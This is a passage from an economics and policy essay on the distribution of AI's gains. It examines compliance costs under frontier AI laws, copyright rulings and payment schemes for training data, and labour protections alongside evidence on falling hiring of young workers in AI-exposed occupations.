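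The $10 million is an assumption, and complying with SB 53 may cost much less. Most large developers published safety frameworks before the law required them, so the extra work is mainly keeping the promises in them and filing the reports.

It also helps to compare the cost of compliance with the cost of training a model. An H100 that runs at 40% of its top speed on 16-bit calculations performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The cost of reaching California's threshold is then:

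10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

At $2.50 an hour, that comes to roughly $175 million. A $10 million compliance bill would add 6%, which is unlikely to decide whether anyone enters the market. Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so a developer could reach it for about $17 million, and the same bill would add more than 50%. A European start-up with little revenue therefore has a much better case than an American one that regulation protects its rivals. Better chips will make both thresholds cheaper to reach, which will bring in more small companies unless legislators raise the limits. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, from January 2027, whether to change the state's threshold.

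Revenue thresholds may also discourage companies from growing. A developer with $499 million in sales and a 10% margin earns about $50 million. If a few more sales take it past $500 million, it owes the whole $10 million, and it needs another $100 million in sales to earn that back. In France, where many labour laws apply from the fiftieth employee, far more companies have 49 workers than 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen estimated in 2016 that these laws burdened larger companies as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

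Frontier developers probably won't stop at the threshold in the same way. A company whose revenue grew tenfold in a year, as Anthropic's did in 2025, would go from $500 million to $600 million in about a month. It would lose far more by turning customers away than by paying for an audit. The threshold could matter more to a slow-growing company that trains specialised models.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid both problems by counting spending as well as revenue and by adding duties in steps. Every developer above 10²⁶ operations would publish reports on its models and disclose serious incidents. Only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Licensed verifiers would assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *Obernolte, Trahan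 Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes one sponsor as saying that this limits the bill to a "handful of companies".

The spending test also covers some companies that California exempts. A developer with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would be exempt from most of SB 53, although investors have given it enough money to build a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would require an audit. If the company earned the $200 million in one year, a $10 million audit would cost 5% of that year's revenue, but the company could pay for it from the money it raises for training.

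Liability can put more pressure on large companies even when the law sets no size threshold. If Google and a start-up that has $20 million each caused $1 billion of damage, Google could pay in full and the start-up could pay 2%. The threat of a lawsuit therefore restrains Google more and may give reckless small developers an advantage. Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage, but an insurer might refuse to cover a new company, or charge it more than an established one with years of safety records.

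These replies to the entrenchment argument work as long as only expensive models are dangerous. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a start-up could cheaply train a model that helped people make biological weapons, exempting the start-up would defeat the purpose of the law. But if it weren't exempt, compliance could cost more than the training and leave the market to companies that can afford both.

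### Lessons from privacy and accounting rules

The best-known evidence that regulation favours large technology companies comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated.

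The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. This total can rise even if the largest company gains no customers. Suppose one supplier has four contracts and six others have one each. The leader has 40% of the market and the others have 10% each, so the squares add up to 2,200. If websites cancel their contracts with two of the smaller suppliers, the leader's four contracts become 50% of the market and the remaining four suppliers have 12.5% each, so the total rises to 3,125. The leader also faces fewer rivals for the next contract.

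By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, although the effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The study is good evidence that a broad rule can quickly hurt small suppliers, but weaker evidence that the harm lasts. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of the apps to the GDPR, and found that new arrivals fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can predict which new apps will become popular.

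These results are a poor guide to the effects of SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, and websites dropped suppliers partly because they feared being liable for a supplier's mistakes. Frontier laws exempt most small companies and create no such liability for customers. Europe's rules for high-risk AI are more comparable to the GDPR. A hospital or employer that must document its AI system may choose Microsoft over an unknown start-up because Microsoft's lawyers have already prepared the paperwork. The Digital Omnibus has postponed both the duties and this effect.

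The White House accord more closely resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American accounting law that made listed companies assess their financial controls and have an outside auditor check them. A 2010 study by Peter Iliev compared small companies on either side of a threshold of $75 million in publicly traded shares. Those above it had to comply first, and their audit fees nearly doubled. If Congress turned the accord into law for every AI company, small ones could expect a similar rise in costs, while the six that signed would hardly notice even a doubled audit bill.

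The accounting example also suggests that auditors could gain from the rules. Four firms audit most of the largest listed companies, and AI auditing could become similarly concentrated if only a few organisations have the necessary experts. The FRONTIER Act would require government investigators to report every year on the market for verifiers and how independent the verifiers are. Developers would still choose and pay their own verifiers unless Congress also required random assignment.

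### Effects on the division of income

Frontier rules move little money directly. If the ten largest developers each spent $50 million a year on audits, reports and lawyers, $500 million would go from their shareholders, or from customers if prices rose, to auditors and other professionals. That is less than 0.0017% of US national income. Fines go to governments, but at the levels set in American laws they would fund very little. The only part of SB 53 meant to share the benefits of AI is its plan for a public computing cluster, which is unfunded.

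An emergency order would move much more money, though not to the public. If the government suspended a model that brought in half of Anthropic's revenue for 90 days, the company would lose about $8 billion in sales at its third-quarter rate. Customers who needed a replacement would turn to OpenAI or Google, whose shareholders would gain. This gives developers a reason to report one another's dangerous models and to exaggerate the danger.

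The largest indirect effect would be on people who never buy AI but benefit when an outside test prevents a disaster. Customers lose out if a rule delays a safe and useful model. Neither effect shows up in the labour share or gives workers more power over their employers.

Pre-emption can affect income more directly, because a broad ban could stop states from helping workers and copyright owners. The June draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call. A newspaper that can't find out whether a developer copied its archive has little to bargain with. The FRONTIER Act's narrower list would probably leave that law alone. But the new bill dropped the workforce measures in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which included new disclosures about layoffs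 and a study of help for displaced workers. Those measures didn't promise workers a share of the savings, but unions could have used the information in negotiations.

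## Does paying for training data spread the gains?

A newspaper that can prove a developer copied its archive may still be owed nothing, because many countries allow at least some of this copying. If the developer does pay, the money goes to the copyright owner, often a publisher, record company or employer rather than the person who did the work. How far the money spreads therefore depends on copyright law, contracts and who collects the payments.

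### Where the copying happens

Training a model involves copying each work several times. A developer copies works into a dataset, formats them and processes them during training and testing (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Programs strip out menus and duplicates and cut the text into tokens. Chips then load the tokens in batches and adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token a little better. The finished model mostly holds statistical patterns, but it can memorise passages that appeared often in the dataset and repeat them to a user.

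Copyright can apply to how a developer obtained a work, to the training, to the finished model or to its answers. Several developers have won on one of these points and lost on another.

### Who has to act

In the United States, developers generally train first, and a copyright owner who objects must sue and argue about fair use. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has a text-and-data-mining exception that lets developers mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner opts out. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique" that generates information such as patterns and correlations. Opting out earns the owner money only if a developer wants the work enough to pay for it.

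EU institutions disagree about whether this is enough. CEPA, a Washington think-tank, reported in early 2026 that the European Parliament was considering requiring developers to license copyrighted works, while a vice-president of the Commission insisted that the text and data mining exception covered AI training.

Japan's exception, in force since 2019, is broader and has no general opt-out. It allows copying for data analysis and other uses that don't involve enjoying a work's content, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the owner. Under official guidance from 2024, for example, a developer must still pay for a database that its owner sells for analysis. The exception also doesn't cover training meant to reproduce the creative expression in the works.

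An Indian government committee proposed nearly the reverse in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and copyright owners couldn't refuse. Once developers sold the resulting product, they would owe a percentage of their revenue. A government-appointed body would set the rate.

Britain allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In 2024 the government proposed an EU-style exception with an opt-out, which musicians, writers and many members of the House of Lords opposed. By March 2026 the government no longer had a preferred option. Developers can avoid the existing law by training abroad, so it is less generous to creators than it appears.

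| Place | Starting point | Who must act | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use, case by case | The owner, by suing | Owners who win, settle or sign a licence |
| EU | Mining allowed unless the owner opts out | The owner, by opting out | Owners whose works developers still want |
| Japan | Analysis allowed, with narrow limits | The owner, by proving unreasonable harm | Mainly sellers of datasets |
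| India (proposed) | Use allowed, payment compulsory | The developer, by paying; creators, by registering | Registered creators, through a collective |
| Britain | Commercial copying needs permission | The developer, if it copies works in Britain | Owners with a licence to sell |

### American courts on fair use

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) summarises. He considered training highly transformative, meaning it gives the books a new purpose, and compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, which he allowed, but it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies.

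If other courts follow Alsup, a developer that wants to train on a book would only have to buy one copy. Half a million books at $15 each would cost $7.5 million. Authors would earn their usual royalty on new copies and nothing on second-hand ones.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors, but he disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal because of market dilution. Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 books a year until thousands of machine-written romances appear at 99 cents each, and her sales fall to 7,000. Even if none of them repeats a sentence of hers, Chhabria would count the loss as harm to her market if training on copyrighted books made them possible. Alsup had rejected this idea, saying that teaching schoolchildren to write well also creates competition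 for authors.

Meta won because the authors suing it had offered almost no evidence of dilution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the facts before the judges, so later cases can come out differently. An experiment published that autumn may help future plaintiffs. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked readers to compare short passages by trained writers with AI imitations of 50 award-winning authors. Expert readers disliked the imitations when the model had only received instructions, but preferred them once the researchers had trained it further on an author's complete works, at a typical cost of $81 per author. This supports Chhabria's worry, although readers who prefer a short AI passage may not buy an AI novel.

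The dilution theory could help many more creators than a rule against word-for-word copying, but it is hard to prove. An author must separate the effect of training on copyrighted books from everything else that lowers sales.

The first American appeal ruling on AI training, issued on 29 September 2026, went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 practice questions with sample answers, basing many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors add to opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held for the court that the headnotes were original enough to protect and that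 Ross's use of them was not fair use.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the court's reasons. Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the use was barely transformative, even though Ross's customers never saw a headnote. The headnotes were largely factual, which slightly favoured Ross. Ross had taken less than 0.1% of them, but it didn't need any, because it could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions. Ross also meant to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

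This reasoning threatens a developer whose product competes directly with the works it copied, such as a news chatbot trained on newspapers. It applies less clearly to a general model that writes software, partly because Ross's system generated no text of its own. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately. Not all writers' groups welcome the result. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use.

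Judges also disagree about whether an owner can claim the licence fee it would have charged for training. The lower court in the Ross case counted harm to Thomson Reuters' potential market for training data, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count such losses. Chhabria called the argument for counting them circular, because owners can demand a fee only if the law already requires permission.

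The New York Times may have a better case than the authors who sued Meta. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and showed the court long passages of its articles that a model had repeated almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used contrived prompts to get them. In April 2025 a judge let the main claims go ahead, but by early 2026 the court had not ruled on fair use. If the Times wins, the damages will go to the newspaper. Its staff reporters don't own the copyright in their articles, so they will gain only if the newspaper shares the money or hires more reporters.

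### European courts on models and their answers

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that Stability had trained its image generator in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected this argument because the model's parameters did not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow point about its trademarks, and later received permission to appeal on whether a model can be an illegal copy.

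A week after the London ruling, a Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover copies that stay in a model. OpenAI could appeal. The question matters greatly for open-weight models, because if a model contains illegal copies, anyone who publishes its parameters, or perhaps hosts them for customers, may also infringe copyright.

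The EU's top court is now considering its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google because the Gemini chatbot retrieves news articles from the web and uses them to answer questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges not to rule on training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the company's articles. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, still offers a provisional view that training involves copying but that the mining exception generally allows it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that under this view developers must have lawful access to the works and may not collect them from obvious pirate sites.

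Szpunar is stricter about chatbots' answers. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he considers a chatbot free to repeat the facts in an article, but it may infringe the publisher's rights if it reuses the wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. Getting around a paywall can also be an infringement. He would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such copying is part of its business model or it hasn't taken effective steps to prevent it. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

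If they agree with him, European publishers will have more to sell for use in chatbot answers than for training. That may suit newspapers, because a developer can train on an old article once but needs new articles every day to answer questions about the news. A novelist gains much less, since people rarely look to novels for current information.

In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the law professor Schrepel (2026) objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain, although no competition authority has found that they can. His doubt seems reasonable, because if one Hungarian news site blocks Gemini, Google can take the same facts from another.

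### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

Anthropic settled the authors' case for $1.5 billion before a trial over the pirated copies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, lists 482,460 eligible works, so the settlement comes to $3,109 per work before costs. Owners had filed claims for 440,490 of the works by April.

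The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The lawyers had first planned to ask for 20% of the fund but got 6.8%. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two firms left out of the award have appealed. The rest of the fund goes to owners who filed claims, who also share the money for unclaimed works, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

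| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500 million |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101.6 million |
| Estimated administration | −$15 million |
| Left for owners | about $1,383 million |
| Per claimed work (440,490) | about $3,140 |
| Author's share, if split equally with the publisher | about $1,570 |

The calculation leaves out the lawyers' expenses and assumes that every claim is valid. An equal split is the default for most trade books, but some contracts give the author more or less. The median American author earned about $2,000 from books in 2022, so $1,570 is a lot of money for many writers. Anthropic takes in $1.5 billion of revenue in about eight days at its third-quarter rate.

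The settlement did not set a price for training. Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful, and the money settled claims over how Anthropic obtained and copied the pirated books up to August 2025. Fortune (2026) describes the payments as following Anthropic's use of pirated books to train Claude, but Anthropic has told the court that none of its commercially released models was trained on the two pirate collections. Authors can still sue over Claude's answers and over anything the company does in future.

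Many authors got nothing. A book qualified only if its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time, which many foreign and self-published writers never do. The number of eligible books is less than 7% of the number of pirated files, though many of those files were duplicates. Some authors who qualified also complained. AI Law Wiki (2026) describes an objection that several books under one registration counted as a single work, so an author with more than 40 books might be paid for only one.

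Another objector argued that the settlement made piracy cheaper than licensing. The claim is hard to test, but in 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years, split equally between author and publisher. By that measure, a pirated book cost Anthropic less than a licence. But the company also paid for books it says it never used in a released model, and at trial it could have lost up to $72 billion, based on the legal maximum of $150,000 a work.

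### Who collects the licence fees

The largest known licensing deals have gone to large copyright owners. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI would pay News Corp, the Journal's parent company, more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Each deal's annual value is about 1% of the publisher's yearly revenue or less, so licensing at these prices would not rescue a newspaper that lost its readers to chatbots.

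Whether writers share the fee depends on their contracts. HarperCollins asked its authors for consent and gave them half. Le Monde has agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its AI income. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, earned about $75 million from AI licences in 2024, and some academics complained that nobody had asked them.

Small creators also have a weak bargaining position, even when they own their work. Suppose 1,000 similar photo archives together add $100 million to the value of a model, but removing any one would reduce that value by only $10,000. A developer that negotiates with each owner separately will pay no more than $10,000 to each, or $10 million in total. If the owners bargained as a group and could all refuse together, they could ask for a share of the full $100 million, while a record company whose songs have no close substitute can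 bargain effectively without a group.

Under a collective licence, one society signs a contract for all its members and divides the money among them. STIM, a Swedish songwriters' society, launched such a licence for AI music companies in 2025. American copyright owners could do the same with less antitrust risk if Congress passed the exemption that the White House has proposed.

Belgium goes further for authors and performers who have signed away their rights. A 2022 law gives them a right, which they cannot waive, to claim payment directly from streaming and content-sharing services through a collecting society. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Press release No 168/26* (2026), Szpunar thinks EU law allows such a right in principle, but he considers some of the Belgian details unlawful and says creators must still be able to license their work for free. The law does not concern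 AI, but a similar right to payment for training would help the freelance reporter in the opening example, whose newspaper group kept the whole $20 million.

### A levy on revenue

Governments could also charge developers a percentage of their revenue and use the money to pay creators, whether or not they have joined a collecting society or signed a contract. Many European countries already compensate artists for private copying in a similar way, through levies on copying devices and blank media.

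Suppose AI developers earn $100 billion a year in a country that charges them a 2% levy. The levy raises $2 billion, leaving $1.8 billion after 10% goes on administration. If half goes to copyright owners and half directly to three million creators, each creator receives an average of $300 a year. The statutory licence for American internet radio splits royalties in roughly this way, with half going to a recording's copyright owner and half to its performers, including 5% of the total for session musicians and backing singers.

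A fund that pays creators an average of $300 could divide the money equally or by how much of each creator's work is used. If it paid equally, someone who had written three blog posts would get the same $300 as a historian with ten books. If it paid by use, and the busiest 1% of creators had supplied 30% of the material, each of them would receive $9,000 and everyone else about $210. Paying by use seems fairer, but it requires detailed records of training data and gives people a reason to flood the web with machine-written text to claim a share.

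If developers passed on the whole levy, the average price of a million tokens would rise from 68 cents to just over 69 cents. If Anthropic couldn't raise its prices, it would lose nearly a fifth of its adjusted operating profit. The levy would also miss companies that make money from AI indirectly. Meta can use a model to sell more adverts without selling access to the model, so officials would have to decide how much of its advertising revenue to count.

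The $1.8 billion in the example is a large sum for artists but less than 0.006% of US national income. A levy could replace some of the income creators lose to AI, but it would do almost nothing for the call-centre workers, because their employer usually owns the recordings of their conversations with customers.

| | Individual deals | Collective licence | Levy on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small creators | Little, unless a contract passes money on | Paid if they register; rules of the society decide how much | Widest coverage, but small payments |
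| Large catalogue owners | Gain most, and can refuse | Give up some bargaining power | Paid by formula, and cannot refuse |
| New developers | Large bills before the first sale | One contract, perhaps with a fee that grows with sales | Owe little until they have sales |
| Open-weight models | A fee with few sales to recover it from | Workable if hosting companies pay | Free downloads owe nothing; private users escape |

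### Do data fees keep newcomers out?

Opponents of compulsory payment argue that only the richest developers could afford it. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, thinks a duty to license every piece of content would be a major barrier, and warns that countries with strict rules may lose the chance to build models that understand their own languages and cultures. He sees a direct trade-off between easier access to data and larger payments to its owners. He prefers the EU's opt-out, and notes that copyright still protects creators against infringing answers. Meta funded his study, so his recommendation deserves some caution, but the trade-off exists wherever developers pay a fixed price.

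If a developer needed 20 archives at $20 million each, its data would cost $400 million. That is about 1% of Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate. A newcomer training a model at California's threshold would spend roughly $175 million on computing power, and the archives would more than triple its total cost. Fixed fees therefore protect established developers much more than do the audits and reports that frontier laws require.

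A percentage fee works differently. With *F* for the fixed price of the archives, *t* for the percentage and *R* for a developer's yearly revenue, the percentage is cheaper whenever

*R* < *F* / *t*

If the $400 million bought one year's access, a fee of 2% of yearly revenue would be cheaper for any developer earning less than $20 billion. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would owe $200,000. Anthropic, with $67 billion, would owe $1.3 billion, more than three times the fixed price. The largest developers therefore have a reason to prefer fixed fees, while newcomers should want a percentage fee. Creators' groups should perhaps want a percentage fee too, because their income would then grow with the industry.

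The reply to Biga is convincing for a levy or a compulsory licence, but less so for private deals. An owner who can refuse may demand a minimum payment in advance, as record companies have often done with streaming services. An owner may also have reasons not to sell. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026), Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had obtained Westlaw headnotes through a contractor after being refused a licence. Ross promised the same service at a lower price, so Thomson Reuters had little reason to help it at any percentage. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. Its closure benefited Thomson Reuters and deprived lawyers of a cheaper competitor to Westlaw.

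Only a right to use the data, such as fair use or a compulsory licence, solves that problem. But a compulsory licence takes away a creator's right to refuse, and $300 a year may be poor compensation for a novelist who objects to AI on principle. A government could limit the harm by letting individual authors refuse while requiring companies with large catalogues to license on equal terms.

Newcomers can also avoid some of the cost by using free material. In 2025 researchers released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text. They trained two small models on it that roughly matched Meta's early Llama models of the same size, built with similar computing power. Those models are far behind the frontier, but the result suggests that a start-up can build a useful product first and pay for newer or more specialised works when it has customers. Fees would hurt start-ups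 most in fields like law, medicine and news, where one or two companies own the best material and may be selling their own AI products.

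## Do labour protections secure workers a share?

Musicians and publishers can sell something that AI developers want. But most employees own neither their tools nor the records of their work, so their share of the gains from AI depends on how well they can bargain with their employers.

Economists often describe this bargain with a formula. Let *Y* be what a worker produces, *o* her outside option (what she could earn elsewhere) and *b* her share of the surplus above it:

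pay = *o* + *b* × (*Y* − *o*)

Suppose a worker produces 100, could earn 60 elsewhere, and gets half of the difference on top of that 60. Her pay is 80 and the employer keeps 20. AI then raises her output to 130, but other employers are automating the same work, so she could now earn only 40 elsewhere, and her share of the difference drops to a quarter. Her pay falls to 62.5 and the employer keeps 67.5.

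Most of the damage to her pay comes from her smaller share. If only output had changed, she would have earned 95. If her outside option had also worsened but her share had stayed the same, she would have earned 85, still more than before AI. She earns less than before only if her share falls below about 44%.

Her share can fall this far even if she negotiates as well as ever, because the employer now needs her less. Before AI, the employer made nothing from her job if she walked out. If software can now earn it 45 without her, the two of them have only 130 − 40 − 45 = 45 left to divide. An equal split gives her 22.5 on top of her outside option of 40, for the same total of 62.5. A strike also puts less pressure on the employer if software can keep earning it money while workers are out.

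| Protection | What it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Union bargaining over pay | Her share of the surplus | A rise from 25% to 35% adds 9 to her pay |
| Ban on layoffs | What the employer can earn without her | Pay returns to 85 if software can no longer replace her |
| Layoff notice | When the employer can replace her | Pay continues for a few more months |
| Retraining, portable benefits | Her outside option | A rise from 40 to 50 adds 7.5 |
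| Limits on automated management | How hard she works for her pay | No direct effect on pay |

The formula applies only to people who have a job. Someone the employer decides not to hire gets the outside option of 40, whatever the staff have negotiated.

### Fewer openings for young people

The best-known American evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do or assist. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89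 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, and there was no sign that they dismissed more of them. Base pay did not diverge in the same way. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant.

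Iscenko and Millet (2026), replying to an earlier version that put the gap at 16%, argue that AI is not the likely explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it is. Exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. That adjustment is hard to interpret, because AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university. Higher interest rates look like a weaker explanation, since the gap kept growing long after rates peaked.

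French employers have also cut back on young recruits. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a study by the central bank and the business school HEC Paris, which found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Departures of young people from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively. If employers in exposed fields once hired 100 young people a year and lost 90, they would now hire 72 and lose 69. They would still hire slightly more young people than they lost, but graduates would have 28 fewer openings. Banque de France's *Generative AI* finds no significant difference in total employment between intensive users of AI and other firms.

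Hiring of young Canadians fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in jobs where AI is more likely to replace people, according to a Statistics Canada study of labour force surveys up to August 2026, described in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Among people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in the first group of jobs and from 3.2% to 3% in the second. The hiring rate in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, find that the weakness in hiring is concentrated among teenagers, who rarely do the office work that AI threatens most.

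The Bank of Canada, however, finds that unemployed people have found it increasingly hard to get highly exposed jobs. The estimated gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, according to The Logic. The different starting dates and measures may each explain part of the disagreement. If an industry with 1,000 employees hires 30 people, its hiring rate is 3% however many people are looking for work, but their chance of finding a job drops from 30% to 20% if their number rises from 100 to 150.

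Denmark has the best data on who uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the tools arrived. It ruled out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Even workers who reported large productivity gains earned no more as a result. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, so employers may have received extra work for the same pay, though the study doesn't measure the value of that work.

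The same researchers found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This is good evidence against the idea that firms buy AI and then stop recruiting, but weaker evidence against a wider effect. A bank that holds back on hiring because it expects AI to do junior work next year would count as a firm that hasn't adopted AI. The Danish records also end in December 2024, eighteen months before the American ones, and AI has become much better at working alone since then.

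AI probably explains some of the missing jobs in the United States and France, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of other changes. The studies agree more closely that young people are struggling because employers are hiring less. Labour laws that restrict dismissals can't help people who were never hired.

### Layoff notice and AI disclosure

American law gives most workers little protection against layoffs. The WARN Act of 1988 makes companies with at least 100 employees give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which at a single site generally means at least 50 people and a third of the staff. The call-centre owner in the earlier example could dismiss 40 of 100 people without triggering it. New York's version would cover those 40 workers and give them 90 days' notice. For someone on $40,000 a year, that is worth nearly $10,000 in pay while she looks for another job, but the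 owner keeps the saving after that.

Since March 2025, New York has also asked employers who file layoff notices whether automation contributed to the layoffs. Bloomberg reported almost a year later that no company had said yes. Perhaps AI had eliminated few jobs, but employers also had good reason not to report it, since doing so invites bad publicity and brings them no benefit. With investors, however, a company may prefer to blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales.

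Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a broader disclosure in November 2025. Their bill would make large companies report every quarter how many people they had dismissed and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of AI. The count of unfilled vacancies would come much closer to measuring the problem that the employment studies describe. The bill went to a Senate committee and faces the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

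Other countries make dismissal more expensive. In Germany, a works council elected by staff can usually demand a severance plan before a large layoff. A common starting point is half a month's pay per year of service, which would give someone with ten years at the call centre about $16,700. Beijing's labour authorities went further in December 2025. They publicised a case in which arbitrators held that choosing to adopt AI did not by itself give an employer legal grounds to dismiss a worker. Such rules raise the cost of replacing employees, and so protect the share of the surplus they can bargain for.

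### When software is the manager

An employer can also take the gain without dismissing anyone. If software that times every conversation makes a call-centre worker handle 60 calls a day instead of 50, and she still earns $160 a day, her pay per call falls from $3.20 to $2.67. Limits on automated management are meant to prevent this, or at least to give workers someone to complain to.

In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems and stopped them from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October as too broad. An older California law addresses the pace of warehouse work by making employers disclose quotas and banning those that leave no time for breaks. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions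 such as hiring and dismissal, and has banned uses that discriminate.

These laws differ in how much they could change the division of gains. A right to human review may protect someone from unfair dismissal, but the manager can still approve the quota the software proposed. A limit on the quota gives the worker part of the gain as an easier day.

The EU has gone furthest in protecting people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put its Platform Work Directive into national law. Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* lists human oversight of algorithmic management among the directive's aims. For example, platforms are not allowed to let software alone close a worker's account.

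The directive may affect pay more through its rules on employment status. If a platform controls how someone works, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Next Web's *EU employment law 2026 moved the burden of proof to you* adds that the presumption continues to apply while the platform contests it. Unlike a self-employed courier, an employee can claim paid holidays and the minimum wage, where there is one. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that 5.5 million of the EU's 28 million platform workers might be wrongly classed as self-employed.

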